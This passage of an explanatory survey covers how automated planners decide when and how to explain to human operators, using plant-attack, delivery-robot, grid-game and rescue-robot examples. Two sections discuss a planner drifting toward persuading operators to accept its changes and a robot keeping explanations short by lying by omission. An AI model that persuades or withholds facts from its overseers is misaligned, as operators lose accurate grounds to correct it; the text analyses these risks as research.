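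An explanation that repeats the false reading would only make the second operator more confident. Even the evidence message fails if the attacker has also falsified the flow meters. The operator then needs a reading that the attacker cannot change through the network, such as a mechanical gauge on the tank, and the best message may be a request to go and look at it. Walking to the tank takes longer than reading a message, so the most reliable message may also cause the longest delay. If the tank really is almost empty and the trip takes more than three minutes, the tank will run dry before the operator reports back.

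### Would the planner learn to persuade?

A planner rewarded for each change the operator accepts would choose the reassurance message. This message has the highest acceptance rate in the table, at 97.6%, but the plant does worse with it than with silence.

The planner in the two papers maximises utility instead, so acceptance has no value of its own. Adepu and colleagues list a better ability to override the system's decisions as a benefit of explaining, which would make no sense if the aim were agreement. The project's goals, as listed by SoS-VO, also include giving people ways to correct inappropriate automated behaviour.

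Rewarding correct judgements would not be enough either. The evidence and reassurance messages produce almost the same share of correct judgements, 93.8% and 93.6%, but very different losses. An operator who accepted everything would be right 95% of the time, more often than with any of the three messages, but would never prevent a flood. The reward has to reflect the plant's loss from each error, as utility can, rather than just count correct judgements.

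But a planner that maximises utility may still end up persuading people, because it calculates utility from its own estimate of how often it is wrong. If it sets b to 0, every override counts as a loss, and apart from the cost of the messages, maximising utility is the same as maximising acceptance. A small error in b can have a similar effect. Suppose the planner estimates b at 1%, the evidence message still costs 5, and the reassurance message is short and costs only 1. The planner would then calculate these net gains over silence:

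| Message | Net gain if b is 1% | Net gain if b is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | −1.4 | 4.9 |
| Reassurance | 1.4 | −2.0 |

The planner therefore reassures the operator. If 5% of changes are actually mistaken, it has chosen the worse of the two messages, even though its reward did not depend on the operator's acceptance.

Whether the model avoids persuasion depends largely on how it represents the controller's mistakes. Li and colleagues assume that the operator may notice problems the system misses, so their model has to allow for changes that look sound but are wrong, and b has to be above 0.

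A planner of this kind calculates its choices from an operator model rather than learning them from rewards, so it would not discover persuasion by trial and error. The risk of persuasion would grow if engineers updated the operator model from the plant's logs. The logs immediately record whether an operator accepted a change, but it is often impossible to establish whether that decision was correct. When an operator overrules a change, nobody sees what the change would have done, so a wrong override may look like a sensible precaution. A team that needed data quickly might therefore use acceptance as a substitute for good judgement.

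### What the two versions tested

Li and colleagues presented an early version in 2020 as a five-minute talk, *Explanation for Human-on-the-loop*, in a conference track for new ideas and emerging results. It already included the definition and the planning method.

The 2022 version adds the evaluation on the industrial control system and shifts the emphasis from the operator's confidence to what the operator knows and can do. The difference matters because an operator may have well-calibrated doubts about the controller and still not know which reading to check.

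Neither abstract specifies which attacks or operator characteristics the researchers varied, reports how much utility the explanations added, or mentions human participants. Without such participants, the evaluation can show that the planner makes sensible choices for an assumed operator, but not that real operators behave as assumed.

The wider project did run an experiment with people, but it tested a different approach. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #10* describes that approach as answering users' "why" and "why not" questions when their aims may differ from the planner's. In the robot study from Garlan's talk, which took this approach, participants judged a route against priorities they already knew. A plant operator has to find out whether a reading is true, and a clear explanation of the controller's priorities does not help with that. The large improvement in the robot study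 is therefore weak evidence that h would rise similarly.

Looking at other kinds of decisions, Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) noted in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans* that many studies had failed to support the idea that explaining a model's predictions helps people make better decisions. They gave medical diagnosis and predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes as examples of where such models are used. A designer should therefore not assume that h1 is higher than h0, even for a message that seems clear and relevant.

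Fung, Zeng and Bauer interviewed 18 practitioners who protect industrial control systems to find out why AI-based attack detection is still rarely used. They described work that included coordinating how operators respond to alarms. The two control-system papers, however, describe an operator who decides alone. If the operator has to consult a colleague before overruling the controller, the delay includes that conversation as well as the reading time. A two-minute phone call would use up most of the three minutes before the tank runs dry.

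## Warning the operator in advance: a delivery robot and the cost of interruption

In the plant and on the news website, the system delays the adaptation while the operator reads the explanation. If a system can predict that it will need the operator's help, it can send the message earlier, so that the operator reads it while the system is still working on another task. This may eliminate the delay, but the message still interrupts the operator and takes their attention.

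In *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021) call an advance warning to the operator a preparatory notification and treat it as a tactic. Their example is a robot and a person who deliver goods together. Garlan and Schmerl describe the study as an extension of their group's earlier framework.

### How a notice prepares someone

People who are unexpectedly interrupted often start the new task without understanding its context. Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building but cannot climb stairs. When the lift is out of order, a worker has to take the parcels up. If the robot turns up unannounced, the worker has to stop sorting letters and find out which parcels go to which floor and which are fragile. With a few minutes' notice, the worker could learn this before the robot arrives.

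The 2021 framework describes the effect of a notice in terms of *task context comprehension*, or how well the person understands the task's situation. A loud signal with no information about the parcels would therefore do little good. The planner decides whether to send a notice, when, and in what form, based on the worker's training, the possibility that the worker may ignore the notice, and the state of the system and its surroundings.

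The basic rule for explanations needs two changes to cover this case. The chance that the operator takes the message in now has two parts: n, the chance that they attend to it at all, and k, the chance that they understand it in time and still remember it when the task begins. There is also a chance, a, that the task arises. A notice is worth sending when

a × n × k × (p1 − p0) × V > C

The form of the notice affects n and C, and its timing affects k. The worker has no time to read a notice that comes too late and may forget one that comes too early. The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that V = 100, that the task is certain to arise, and that preparation raises a new worker's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 and an experienced worker's from 0.8 to 0.9.

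| Notice | n | k | Cost | Net gain, new worker | Net gain, experienced worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 10 minutes before | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Text, 3 minutes before | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Spoken, 3 minutes before | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 14.3 | −1.9 |
| Spoken, 20 seconds before | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | −1.9 | −7.3 |

The system should speak to the new worker but text the experienced one, so training affects the form of the notice as well as whether to send one. For both workers, a spoken notice at the last moment is worse than no notice.

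The planner can do better by combining messages. Suppose it sends the new worker a text three minutes ahead, and the robot speaks a minute later only if the worker has not opened the text. If k is 0.8 by then, the spoken notice adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 30 − 10 = 11.6 in the half of cases where it is used, or 5.8 on average. The total is 11.5 + 5.8 = 17.3, more than either message achieves alone. Comparing only single messages would miss this option, but a policy in a Markov decision process can include it.

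The lift may also turn out to be working, in which case the notice interrupts the worker for nothing. For the new worker, the spoken notice at three minutes is worth sending only if the chance of needing help is above 41%, while the text is worth sending from 15%. The earlier the system sends the notice, the less certain it is that the task will arise. Workers who receive many needless notices will probably start to ignore them, which lowers n for later notices.

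Sending the message early mainly helps operators who gain little from the message itself. On the news website, explaining to such an operator was worthwhile only if the delay was very short. An early notice causes no delay, so its benefit only has to outweigh the interruption.

### Alert now, or let the person find out later

Two decades earlier, Microsoft researchers Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) had worked out, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, how to weigh the disruption of alerting a user to an email immediately against the loss from letting the message wait.

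The cost of alerting depends on what the user is doing, which the software can only estimate from signs such as the calendar, sounds in the room and activity at the keyboard. The expected cost is therefore an average over the possible states of attention:

cost of alerting = Σ p(state) × cost of interrupting in that state

The value of alerting is the loss it prevents. Horvitz and colleagues assume that users check their email from time to time anyway, so an alert only brings forward the moment when they read the message:

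value of alerting = expected time until the user would look anyway × expected loss per minute of delay

They call the expected loss per minute the message's expected criticality. The system should alert the user if the value exceeds the cost.

In the letter-sorting example, again with invented numbers, the cost of interrupting the worker is 12 if the worker is concentrating and 2 if the work is light. The system's message is urgent with probability 0.4 and otherwise routine. Each minute of delay loses 1.5 if it is urgent and 0.25 if it is routine, so its expected criticality is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.75 per minute. The worker would look at the phone in 8 minutes anyway, so the alert is worth 0.75 × 8 = 6.

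- If the worker is concentrating with probability 0.3, the alert costs 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5, and the system should send it.
- If that probability is 0.7, the alert costs 9, and the system should let the message wait.

The break-even point is a probability of 0.4. But if the worker would not look at the phone for 15 minutes, the alert would be worth 11.25, and the system should send it in both cases.

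The basic rule for explanations assumes that an operator who receives no explanation never learns the information it would have contained. But the operator might read the parcel labels or see the robot coming down the corridor. A notice is then worth less than the rule implies, because the operator would have had part of its benefit without it.

Horvitz and colleagues also consider combining several messages into one alert. If two messages are worth 6 each and an alert has an interruption cost of 9, neither message justifies its own alert. Together they are worth 12, and the combined alert may cost only slightly more than 9. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values can overstate the benefit, since messages that arrive close together may concern the same matter.

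### Waiting for a free moment

A system can also use bounded deferral, which means holding a message until the person is free or a time limit runs out. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out the best limit for a person who is either busy or free, assuming that interrupting a free person has no downside.

Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy person and λ the rate at which busy people become free. If λ stays the same however long the person has already been busy, the system should keep waiting as long as

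f′(t) < λc

where f′(t) is the value the message loses per minute of further delay. The right side is what the system can expect to save per minute by waiting, because the person may become free and make the interruption unnecessary. If the message loses value slowly at first and then quickly, the best limit may be the moment when the two sides become equal. The system should interrupt at that point if waiting for a free moment, however long it took, would cost more on average.

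Preparatory notices fit this pattern well because they lose most of their value shortly before the task. Suppose the new worker becomes free after a minute on average, so λ is 1 per minute, and a spoken notice has an interruption cost of 10. The system should wait as long as the notice loses less than 10 in value per minute. If k falls from 0.9 three minutes before the task to 0.7 one minute before, the notice loses only 2.7 per minute. If k then falls to 0.3 in the next 40 seconds, the loss rises to about 16 per minute. Starting three minutes before the task, the system should therefore wait up to two minutes for a free moment, then speak even if the worker is still busy.

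After two minutes, the worker is still busy in only 14% of cases, so the expected cost of interruption falls from 10 to 1.4. When k is 0.7, the net gain would be 18.9 − 1.4 = 17.5 even if every notice came at the end of the wait, compared with 14.3 for speaking immediately.

### Designing more and less obtrusive notices

Designers of adaptive applications have developed ranges of forms of notice that a planner could choose from, usually assigning them rough levels of attention instead of numerical costs.

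In *Challenging the Need for Transparency, Controllability, and Consistency in Usable Adaptation Design* (2013), Kniewel, Evers and colleagues worked on Meet-U, a phone app that helps people organise and attend events. The app adapts by itself, for example by starting navigation in time for a concert. Under standard design advice, it would announce every adaptation and let the user control it, in the same way each time. They objected that this would keep interrupting people who were walking, driving or talking to friends. They varied how much a notice interrupts, how much it helps the user understand, and how strongly it calls for a reaction.

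They compared four designs: no notice, a strip that appears after the change and has an undo button, a pop-up that counts down ten seconds and lets the user cancel, and a pop-up that asks for permission. Ten people ranked the designs for each of five adaptations. First place earned four points and last place one, so a design could score from 10 to 40 for each adaptation.

| Adaptation | No notice | Undo strip | Countdown | Ask first |
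|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start navigation | 12 | 21 | 29 | 38 |
| Show directions on the car's display | 21 | 26 | 25 | 28 |
| Add an indoor map | 26 | 27 | 26 | 21 |
| Use services at the event | 18 | 28 | 28 | 26 |
| Mute the phone | 22 | 26 | 22 | 30 |

People clearly wanted the app to ask before it started navigation, but for the indoor map, asking was the least popular design. People were split on muting the phone, though the total scores don't show it. Four put "no notice" first, which accounts for 16 of its 22 points. The other six gave it only 6 points between them, so they must all have put it last, and an operator model based on the average would not describe any of the ten people.

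In a larger study with 62 participants, Evers (*The Human in the Loop*, 2014) found no overall preference for a particular design of notice, though people valued understanding and controlling adaptations over having them happen autonomously. Participants may not have minded which design they got, or they may have disagreed, as people did about muting. A planner could use one design for everyone only in the first case.

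The ten Meet-U participants judged descriptions and still images, and nobody interrupted them during another task. Their rankings show what people think they would like, which may not match how much a notice disrupts them when they are busy.

In *Modeling and "smart" prototyping human-in-the-loop interactions for AmI environments*, Gil, Albert and colleagues (2021) give each interaction an *obtrusiveness level*, which combines who starts it (the system or the person) with how much attention it demands (low, slight or high). ("AmI" stands for ambient intelligence, meaning computing built into everyday surroundings.) Their main example is a self-driving car that hands control to a person. The request to take over is at the level (system, high), so the car speaks and shows text on the windscreen display. A message about the new driving mode is at (system, slight), so an image and a beep are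 enough. The car can skip this message if the driver has enough experience with autonomous driving.

Before the handover, the car carries out *preparatory actions*. It tells the person to pay attention, asks them to move to the driver's seat and take the wheel, and turns down the radio. Each action depends on a condition, so the car does not ask someone already in the driver's seat to move there. If the person does not take control within ten seconds, the car carries out a fallback plan and brings itself to a state of minimal risk.

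Ten seconds is short for someone who has to change seats, and the handover in this example is not urgent. The car could predict from the route, several minutes ahead, that it will reach a city where it cannot drive by itself. The conditions in this design determine whether an action is necessary. A planner like the one in the 2021 notification study could also work out how early to start.

Gil and colleagues adjust how much attention the system demands from each person. People try out a simulated version, and a machine learning tool infers from their behaviour whether the interactions disturb them. If so, the software switches to less intrusive ones. This may work well for minor messages, but a driver who dislikes spoken requests to take over still needs to hear them. Annoyance during a trial is also easier to detect than the harm from a message someone might later miss. A designer decides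 on the final design and can raise the level again where people overlook something important.

### What an interruption costs

Researchers can put a price on interruptions by asking people how much they would pay to avoid them. They can then compare interruptions with other costs, such as running an extra server. Achloptas and Horvitz describe a study in which two Microsoft employees set such prices for low, medium and high levels of disruption. The employees then watched five hours of video of themselves at work and marked which level applied at each moment.

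The first, a program manager, spent 20% of the time at the high level, for an average of 21 seconds at a time. The second, a software developer, spent 29% of the time there, for an average of 202 seconds at a time. Although both worked at the same company, the same notice would have needed a very different wait for each.

A larger study covered 113 employees over three working days and recorded 4,803 busy spells. These lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and most ended within one to two minutes. Achloptas and Horvitz conclude that a short wait can avoid many disruptive interruptions.

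The waits are probably longer than they suggest, however. For the two employees in the video study, they put the average wait at 11 and 101 seconds, half the length of an average busy spell. This is right only if all spells are equally long. Otherwise, a message that arrives at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long spell, because long spells take up more of the day. For the 113 employees, the average wait would be

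(43² + 52²) / (2 × 43) ≈ 53 seconds

instead of 22. That is still short enough for a notice that the system can send three minutes ahead.

The definition of "busy" is a bigger problem. Employees set their own rules for it, based on which program was active and whether people were talking in the office. Someone who switched programs could count as free while still concentrating on the same problem. The study also measured how long people were busy but didn't measure how much worse they worked after an interruption.

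Experiments on self-driving cars come closer to the robot's situation, because the person is doing something else when the system needs their attention. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021) evaluated handovers with advance notice and explanations. Wang, Gupta and Martelaro's *Non-Emergency Notification Timing for Drivers Doing Non-Driving-Related Tasks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used a four-session study on a desktop driving simulator to examine when a car should pass on important but non-urgent information. A driver may need such information before the next junction, so it may not be able to wait as an office worker's email usually can.

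The robot's planner must count the interruption from the delivery as well as the alert, because the delivery will interrupt the worker either way. Trafton and colleagues (2003) call the time between an alert and the start of the new task the interruption lag. Advance notice lengthens this lag, so the worker can finish a tray of letters before the robot arrives. Suppose an unannounced arrival has an interruption cost of 12, while a notice has a cost of 4 and reduces the cost of the arrival to 5. The notice lowers the total from 12 to 9, but a planner that counted only the 4 would treat it as an added burden.

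The planners that weigh explanations appear to use few such measurements. The 2021 notification study draws on cognitive science for how attention and comprehension work, but that does not establish the cost of interrupting a particular worker. Cámara and colleagues relied on experts or field data for costs and delays. Even Horvitz and colleagues, who had a detailed theory of interruption, had better measurements of messages than of users. They trained their email classifier on about 1,500 messages, and its estimates of criticality correlated at 0.9 with the scores that one of them gave to 200 messages. However, they built their model of the user's attention by hand and were still working on ways to assess the costs of interruption.

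A designer who has to guess these costs can choose a policy that is less sensitive to them. For the new worker in the parcel example, the best single notice changes from spoken to text if speaking costs 13 instead of 10. Sending a text first and speaking only if the worker does not open it is better than either notice alone when speaking costs between 4 and 21.6. If speaking costs 20, this policy gains 12.3, compared with 4.3 for speaking straight away.

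## Fitting the amount of explanation to personality: a grid navigation game

The notification planner took a worker's training into account. Alharbi, Huang and Garlan (2021), in *A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability*, use personality instead, because people may benefit from different amounts and frequencies of explanation. In their virtual game, Grid, a system guides a player across a 5-by-5 board and can give either a short instruction or a longer explanation.

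The choice depends on two traits. *Openness*, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, is an interest in new ideas and experiences, and *need for cognition* is an enjoyment of effortful thought. Alharbi and colleagues combine the two into one score, which the planner uses as a lasting characteristic of the player, much as the capability function in the sensor network study used training.

A single score is convenient but hides differences between people. Suppose it is the average of openness and need for cognition, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A player with openness 0.9 and need for cognition 0.3 scores 0.6, and so does a player with the two values swapped. The first player enjoys new ideas but tires of long chains of reasoning, which the second enjoys. If only need for cognition affects how much a longer message helps, the planner will wrongly treat these two players alike.

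### When a longer message pays

Alharbi and colleagues identify two drawbacks of explaining, the time the explanation takes and the time the person needs to respond. An invented version of the game shows how these delays interact with the trait score.

The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach a hidden target in the bottom right corner. The shortest route takes eight moves. The short message is "Go right." The longer one is "Go right. The target is in the bottom right corner, so every step right or down brings you closer." A player who has heard only the short message may distrust a later instruction and go another way, which is less likely after the longer message.

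On an open grid, every move brings the player one square closer to the target or takes them one square further away. Each wrong move therefore adds exactly two moves to the game, the wrong one and another to make up for it. If a move takes 5 seconds, a mistake costs 10. Suppose the longer message takes 6 seconds more than the short one and lowers the chance of a mistake by δ on each of the k moves that remain on the shortest route. If we ignore mistakes on the extra moves, the longer message pays when

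10 × k × δ > 6

Explaining a single move is worthwhile only if δ is above 0.6, which is a lot to expect from one sentence. When all eight moves are still to come, δ needs to be above just 0.075. The system should therefore explain early in the game or not at all, whatever the player's personality.

Suppose players with a higher trait score, T, gain more from the longer message, so that δ = 0.15 × T.

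| Trait score | δ | Net saving at the start | When the longer message pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | −2.4 seconds | never |
| 0.6 | 0.090 | 1.2 seconds | 7 or more moves left |
| 0.9 | 0.135 | 4.8 seconds | 5 or more moves left |

In this model, explanations are worthwhile during more of the game for players with high scores. If the system explained whenever it expected an explanation to be worthwhile, and had to repeat explanations because players forget them, high scorers would hear more explanation in total.

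### Simulated players

Alharbi and colleagues developed Grid to illustrate their approach. Alharbi's doctoral dissertation, *A Probabilistic Checking Model for Effective Explainability Based on Personality Traits* (2022), covers the same game and evaluates the approach by simulation. It uses PRISM-games, adds the choice of presentation format, and applies the approach to a second system, which helps people invest in stocks.

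Alharbi reports that considering personality improves "a human subject's performance", but the human subject is simulated. Some improvement is also to be expected in such a model. If the simulated players' behaviour depends on their traits, and the planner uses the right formula for this, adding information about the traits can't make its best plan worse, because the plan it would choose without that information is still available. Like the evaluation on the industrial control system, the simulation can't show whether real people behave as the formula assumes.

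### People do want different amounts of detail

Evidence from real people supports the idea behind the planner. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and co-authors, 2025), 698 people ranked six kinds of explanation for an automated decision. Each participant read about one situation, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis, a late arrival or a film recommendation.

On average, people preferred the complete explanation, which lists every cause of the decision. They rated it highest for helping them understand the decision, but found the important information harder to pick out than in most of the shorter explanations. In their comments, many participants praised the shorter explanations for being clear and brief. Giving everyone the complete explanation would therefore give some people more information than they want.

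Preferences also varied with the situation. People who were refused a bank loan favoured short explanations, such as one that described what would have led to approval. For the late arrival, a comparison with the person's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation. People with more education were more likely to find the complete explanation understandable.

*The Drawback of Insight* (2024) recommends less detail for people high in neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions) or uncomfortable with technology. The score in the grid game includes neither trait, so a designer could accept that people differ and still think Alharbi and colleagues chose the wrong traits.

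As in the Meet-U study, Ahn and Alikhani's participants judged descriptions, and what people like may differ from what helps them. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), people decided whether to approve loans with the help of an AI system. They found explanations of what would have changed the AI's prediction harder to understand than a chart of how much each factor contributed. Yet people who received these explanations tended to decide more accurately than people without AI assistance, although the difference narrowly missed the study's strict threshold for significance.

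### Whether these two traits predict it

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), a study of 149 people, found that few personal characteristics mattered, but openness and age were the two linked to how well participants actually understood the explanations. This is some evidence that openness matters, but it doesn't establish that open people gain more from a longer explanation than from a short one, which is the information the planner needs.

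The evidence for need for cognition is weaker. Cau and Spano measured it with six questions and divided their 288 participants into high and low groups. They expected the high group to make better use of explanations and to find the task easier. Among the 192 people who saw explanations, neither difference was significant. For accuracy, the estimate is precise enough that a gap of more than about six percentage points is unlikely.

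They also expected people with a low need for cognition to pay more attention to the AI's prediction than to the explanation. But both groups ranked the explanation above the prediction in importance to their decisions, and below only the details of the loan application. So a low score is a poor reason to assume that someone will ignore an explanation.

However, the loan study is limited evidence about the grid game. It compared different kinds of explanation rather than different lengths of the same explanation. It also tested whether one group did better overall, but the planner's choice depends on whether extra detail helps one group more than the other. Two groups could be equally accurate on average even if one did better with long explanations and the other with short ones.

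Earlier studies that Cau and Spano review found effects in opposite directions. In a 2019 study by Millecamp and colleagues, explanations of music recommendations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need less confident. But in a nutrition study by Gajos and Mamykina, people with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations.

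Who decides when an explanation appears may also matter. In the 2019 music study, people had to open the explanations themselves. In a follow-up where the explanations were always visible, need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived them. Millecamp and colleagues suggest that this change may account for the different results. If so, the trait may mostly predict who asks for an explanation. In the grid game, the system decides when to explain, so the trait may be of little use to the planner.

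The kind of task could also explain some of the disagreement. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) adapted a tutoring system's explanations to students' need for cognition and conscientiousness, and describes learning as more demanding than choosing music. Cau and Spano suspect that the effects of need for cognition fade as tasks become more complex. If they are right, a simple grid game is well suited to finding such effects, but the results would not carry over to an operator whose plant is under attack.

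A planner that gets the direction of personality's effect wrong can do worse than one that ignores personality. Suppose people who like effortful thought work out the reason for an instruction on their own, so that in the invented game δ is actually 0.15 × (1 − T). At the start, the planner from the table gives the longer message to the players with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, which slows them by 1.2 and 4.8 seconds. It gives the player with a score of 0.3 only the short message, although the longer one would have saved 2.4 seconds. Across the three players, it loses an average of 2 seconds per game compared with never explaining, instead of the predicted gain of 2 seconds.

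### What it is worth to know a player's traits

Even if the planner has the direction right, it still has to find out the player's traits, which also takes time. Suppose the three trait scores in the table are equally common and the system explains at most once, at the start. Giving everyone the longer message saves an average of 1.2 seconds per game. If the system knows the scores and skips the message for players who score 0.3, the average saving rises by 0.8 seconds to 2 seconds. At that rate, it would take 38 games to make up for a 30-second questionnaire.

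This benefit shrinks quickly when the traits predict less. Suppose the average δ is still 0.09, but the differences between the players are half as large. The lowest scorer then loses only 0.6 seconds from the longer message, so not giving it to that player saves an average of 0.2 seconds per game. Halving the differences cuts the value of the questionnaire to a quarter, and it now takes 150 games to save the time spent answering it.

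The questionnaire would be more worthwhile where mistakes have worse consequences than a few seconds' delay and the same person uses the system for months. But over that time the system could also observe how the person responds to short and long messages and update its estimate, without assuming that personality predicts those responses.

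## A robot that chooses between explaining and acting as people expect

The planner in the grid game decides how much to tell a player. A group at Arizona State University has developed planners that also decide what to say, based on what the person already believes. Each planner has its own model of the task and an estimate of the person's model, whereas the operator models in the earlier sections mostly contain probabilities of success or error. When the two task models differ, the planner can correct the person's model by explaining, or choose a plan that already makes sense to them.

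### Two maps of one building

Suppose an earthquake has damaged a building. A robot has to photograph a room inside, while a commander outside follows its progress on a map made before the earthquake. Rubble now blocks the main corridor, but only the robot knows this. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Route to the room | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 4 minutes | blocked |
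| Gaps in two collapsed walls | walls intact | 5 minutes |
| Side door | locked | 7 minutes |
| Back passage, after clearing some rubble | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

The maps differ in four facts: the state of the corridor, the two walls and the lock. In general, a model includes the goal and the available actions too, so a commander could also be wrong about what the robot can do.

An *explanation* is a set of corrections to the commander's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model. Researchers call correcting the model in this way *model reconciliation*. To justify the 5-minute route, the robot has to report both gaps and the blocked corridor. If it reported only the gaps, the commander would still expect it to take the corridor. The robot doesn't need to mention the lock, because the side door is slower anyway.

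An *explicable* plan is one the robot can carry out that already looks about as good to the commander as the best plan on the commander's map. It may be worse than the robot's own best plan. No plan in this building is fully explicable, because the commander expects the robot to take the corridor. The back passage comes closest, since the commander at least agrees that it leads to the room.

This definition compares costs, whereas *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) scores a plan from 0 to 1 based on how its actions relate to tasks that a person would recognise.

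### The 2017 trade-off

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined the two approaches. Their planner, MEGA, considers plans that the robot can carry out and that are the best ones in the commander's corrected model. Among these it looks for the lowest value of

|E| + α × (C(π) − C*)

where |E| is the number of corrections, C(π) is what the plan costs the robot, and C* is the cost of the robot's best plan. The designer sets the weight α, which is the number of corrections the robot should be willing to give to save one unit of cost, here a minute.

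| Route | Corrections | Extra minutes | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back passage | 1 | 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Side door | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Gaps in the walls | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The robot clears the rubble in the back passage if α is below 1/3, uses the side door if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and goes through the gaps if α is above 1/2. Even at α = 0 it must give one correction, because the commander's preferred route is impossible. In a demonstration by Chakraborti and colleagues, a real robot likewise cleared rubble and gave one correction when α was low, but took its best route and gave three corrections when α was high.

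If α equals the total number of differences between the models, the planner always chooses the robot's best plan, provided that any worse plan is worse by at least one unit. The unit also matters when α is smaller. With time measured in minutes and α = 0.2, the robot clears the rubble. If the designer switched to seconds and left α unchanged, the five extra minutes would count as 300 and the robot would go through the gaps.

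The formula gives every correction the same weight, which represents the burden on the robot of communicating it. For example, a rescue robot may have a weak radio link that makes each message hard to send. Chakraborti and colleagues leave the mental effort of understanding the corrections to later work. The formula also leaves out interruption, so a correction has the same weight whether the commander is idle or directing an evacuation.

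### Searching through possible beliefs

An ordinary planner searches through sequences of actions, but MEGA searches through versions of the commander's model:

1. It starts with the commander's present model and no corrections.
2. It finds the best plan in that model and checks whether the robot can carry it out. If so, it calculates the value of the formula.
3. It creates new versions of the model, each with one more correction, and repeats the previous step for each. It tries versions with fewer corrections first.
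4. It stops when the best plan in a corrected model is also the robot's own best plan, and returns the plan and explanation with the lowest value so far.

In the damaged building, the best plan without corrections goes through the blocked corridor, so the planner rejects it. Of the four versions with one correction, only the one that marks the corridor as blocked gives a usable plan, which is to take the back passage. Two corrections make the side door available, and three make the gaps available. The search can stop there because any later version needs at least three corrections and can't give a better route.

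The planner needs to search only once for each problem, because it can recalculate the values of the plans it has already found if the designer changes α. But each version of the model is a new planning problem, and the number of versions doubles with each added difference. Chakraborti and colleagues timed the search on three problems from each of two standard test sets. In one set, a Mars rover can now carry all its samples at once, but an observer still expects it to follow an older, more cautious routine. In the other, a robot bartender has learned to work with one hand.

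| Test set | 2 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 1 to 8 seconds | 6 to 126 seconds | 53 to 1,062 seconds |
| Bartender | 2 to 45 seconds | 58 to 4,184 seconds | 953 to 5,576 seconds |

The slowest case took more than an hour and a half, which is far too long for a rescue, although a rover might be able to prepare such plans in advance.

The search can also miss the best answer because it checks only one best plan for each version of the model, even when several are equally good. If the commander's map showed two 4-minute routes, one of them actually blocked, the planner might find the blocked route, reject it, and never check the open one.

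### What the commander ends up believing

When the robot truthfully reports the blocked corridor and takes the back passage, the commander wrongly concludes that this is now the fastest route, because the commander doesn't know about the gaps or the unlocked door. The explanation works only as long as the commander remains unaware of them. If the robot later mentions the door for some other reason, the commander will see that the earlier choice wasted three minutes.

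In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out that a robot can ask questions to find out what a person doesn't know, then use these gaps to keep its explanation short. They note that this could count as lying by omission. For example, a commander who trusts that the back passage is the fastest way might send a second robot down it, and would probably consider the omission a lie.

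### How people responded

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the trade-off with 27 people who played the commander in a computer game. Each player saw 12 maps with a robot's route and had to say whether the route was optimal. Before answering, they could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. Players gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. They believed they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible.

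| Type of plan | Average corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

With these averages, the balanced plan would have the lowest value in the formula when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5. This range is only a rough guide because the averages come from different sets of maps.

Players asked for explanations of balanced plans about as often as they did for the robot's best plans, since both looked wrong on the players' map. They asked less often about explicable plans, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests to players being imperfect planners and to the game rewarding caution.

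The scoring supports this. For a player who intends to answer, an explanation is worth the 5 points it deducts if it raises the chance of being right by at least 5 / 70, or about 7 percentage points. If the player fears an impossible route, the explanation only has to lower the risk of losing 400 points by 1.25 percentage points. So if reading an explanation took a real commander longer than clicking a button, the game probably overstates how often the commander would want one.

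The published counts are also puzzling. They cover 382 plans that required explanations, 25 balanced plans and 40 explicable ones, a total of 447, but 27 people with 12 maps each would see only 324 plans.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports more results from this game. Most players who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. But no comparison group judged the same routes without being able to ask, so the results don't show how much the explanations improved players' judgement.

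The researchers also asked people to write explanations by marking corrections on a teammate's faulty map. Twelve people had to show that their route was correct and optimal, and most often they marked every difference between the maps. Another ten had to do the same with as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest set of corrections that was enough. People can evidently produce the short explanations that the planner looks for, but they may not unless they have a reason to be brief. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so mentioning them all took little effort.

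### Explanations as steps in the plan

MEGA chooses a plan together with a set of corrections, but it does not schedule the corrections as steps in that plan. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats explanations as actions with their own costs and effects, so the robot's plan might be "report the blocked corridor, drive to the door, open it, go through".

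Ordinary planning software handles facts about the world, such as "the corridor is clear", and actions that change them. Sreedharan and colleagues translate the problem into this form in four steps:

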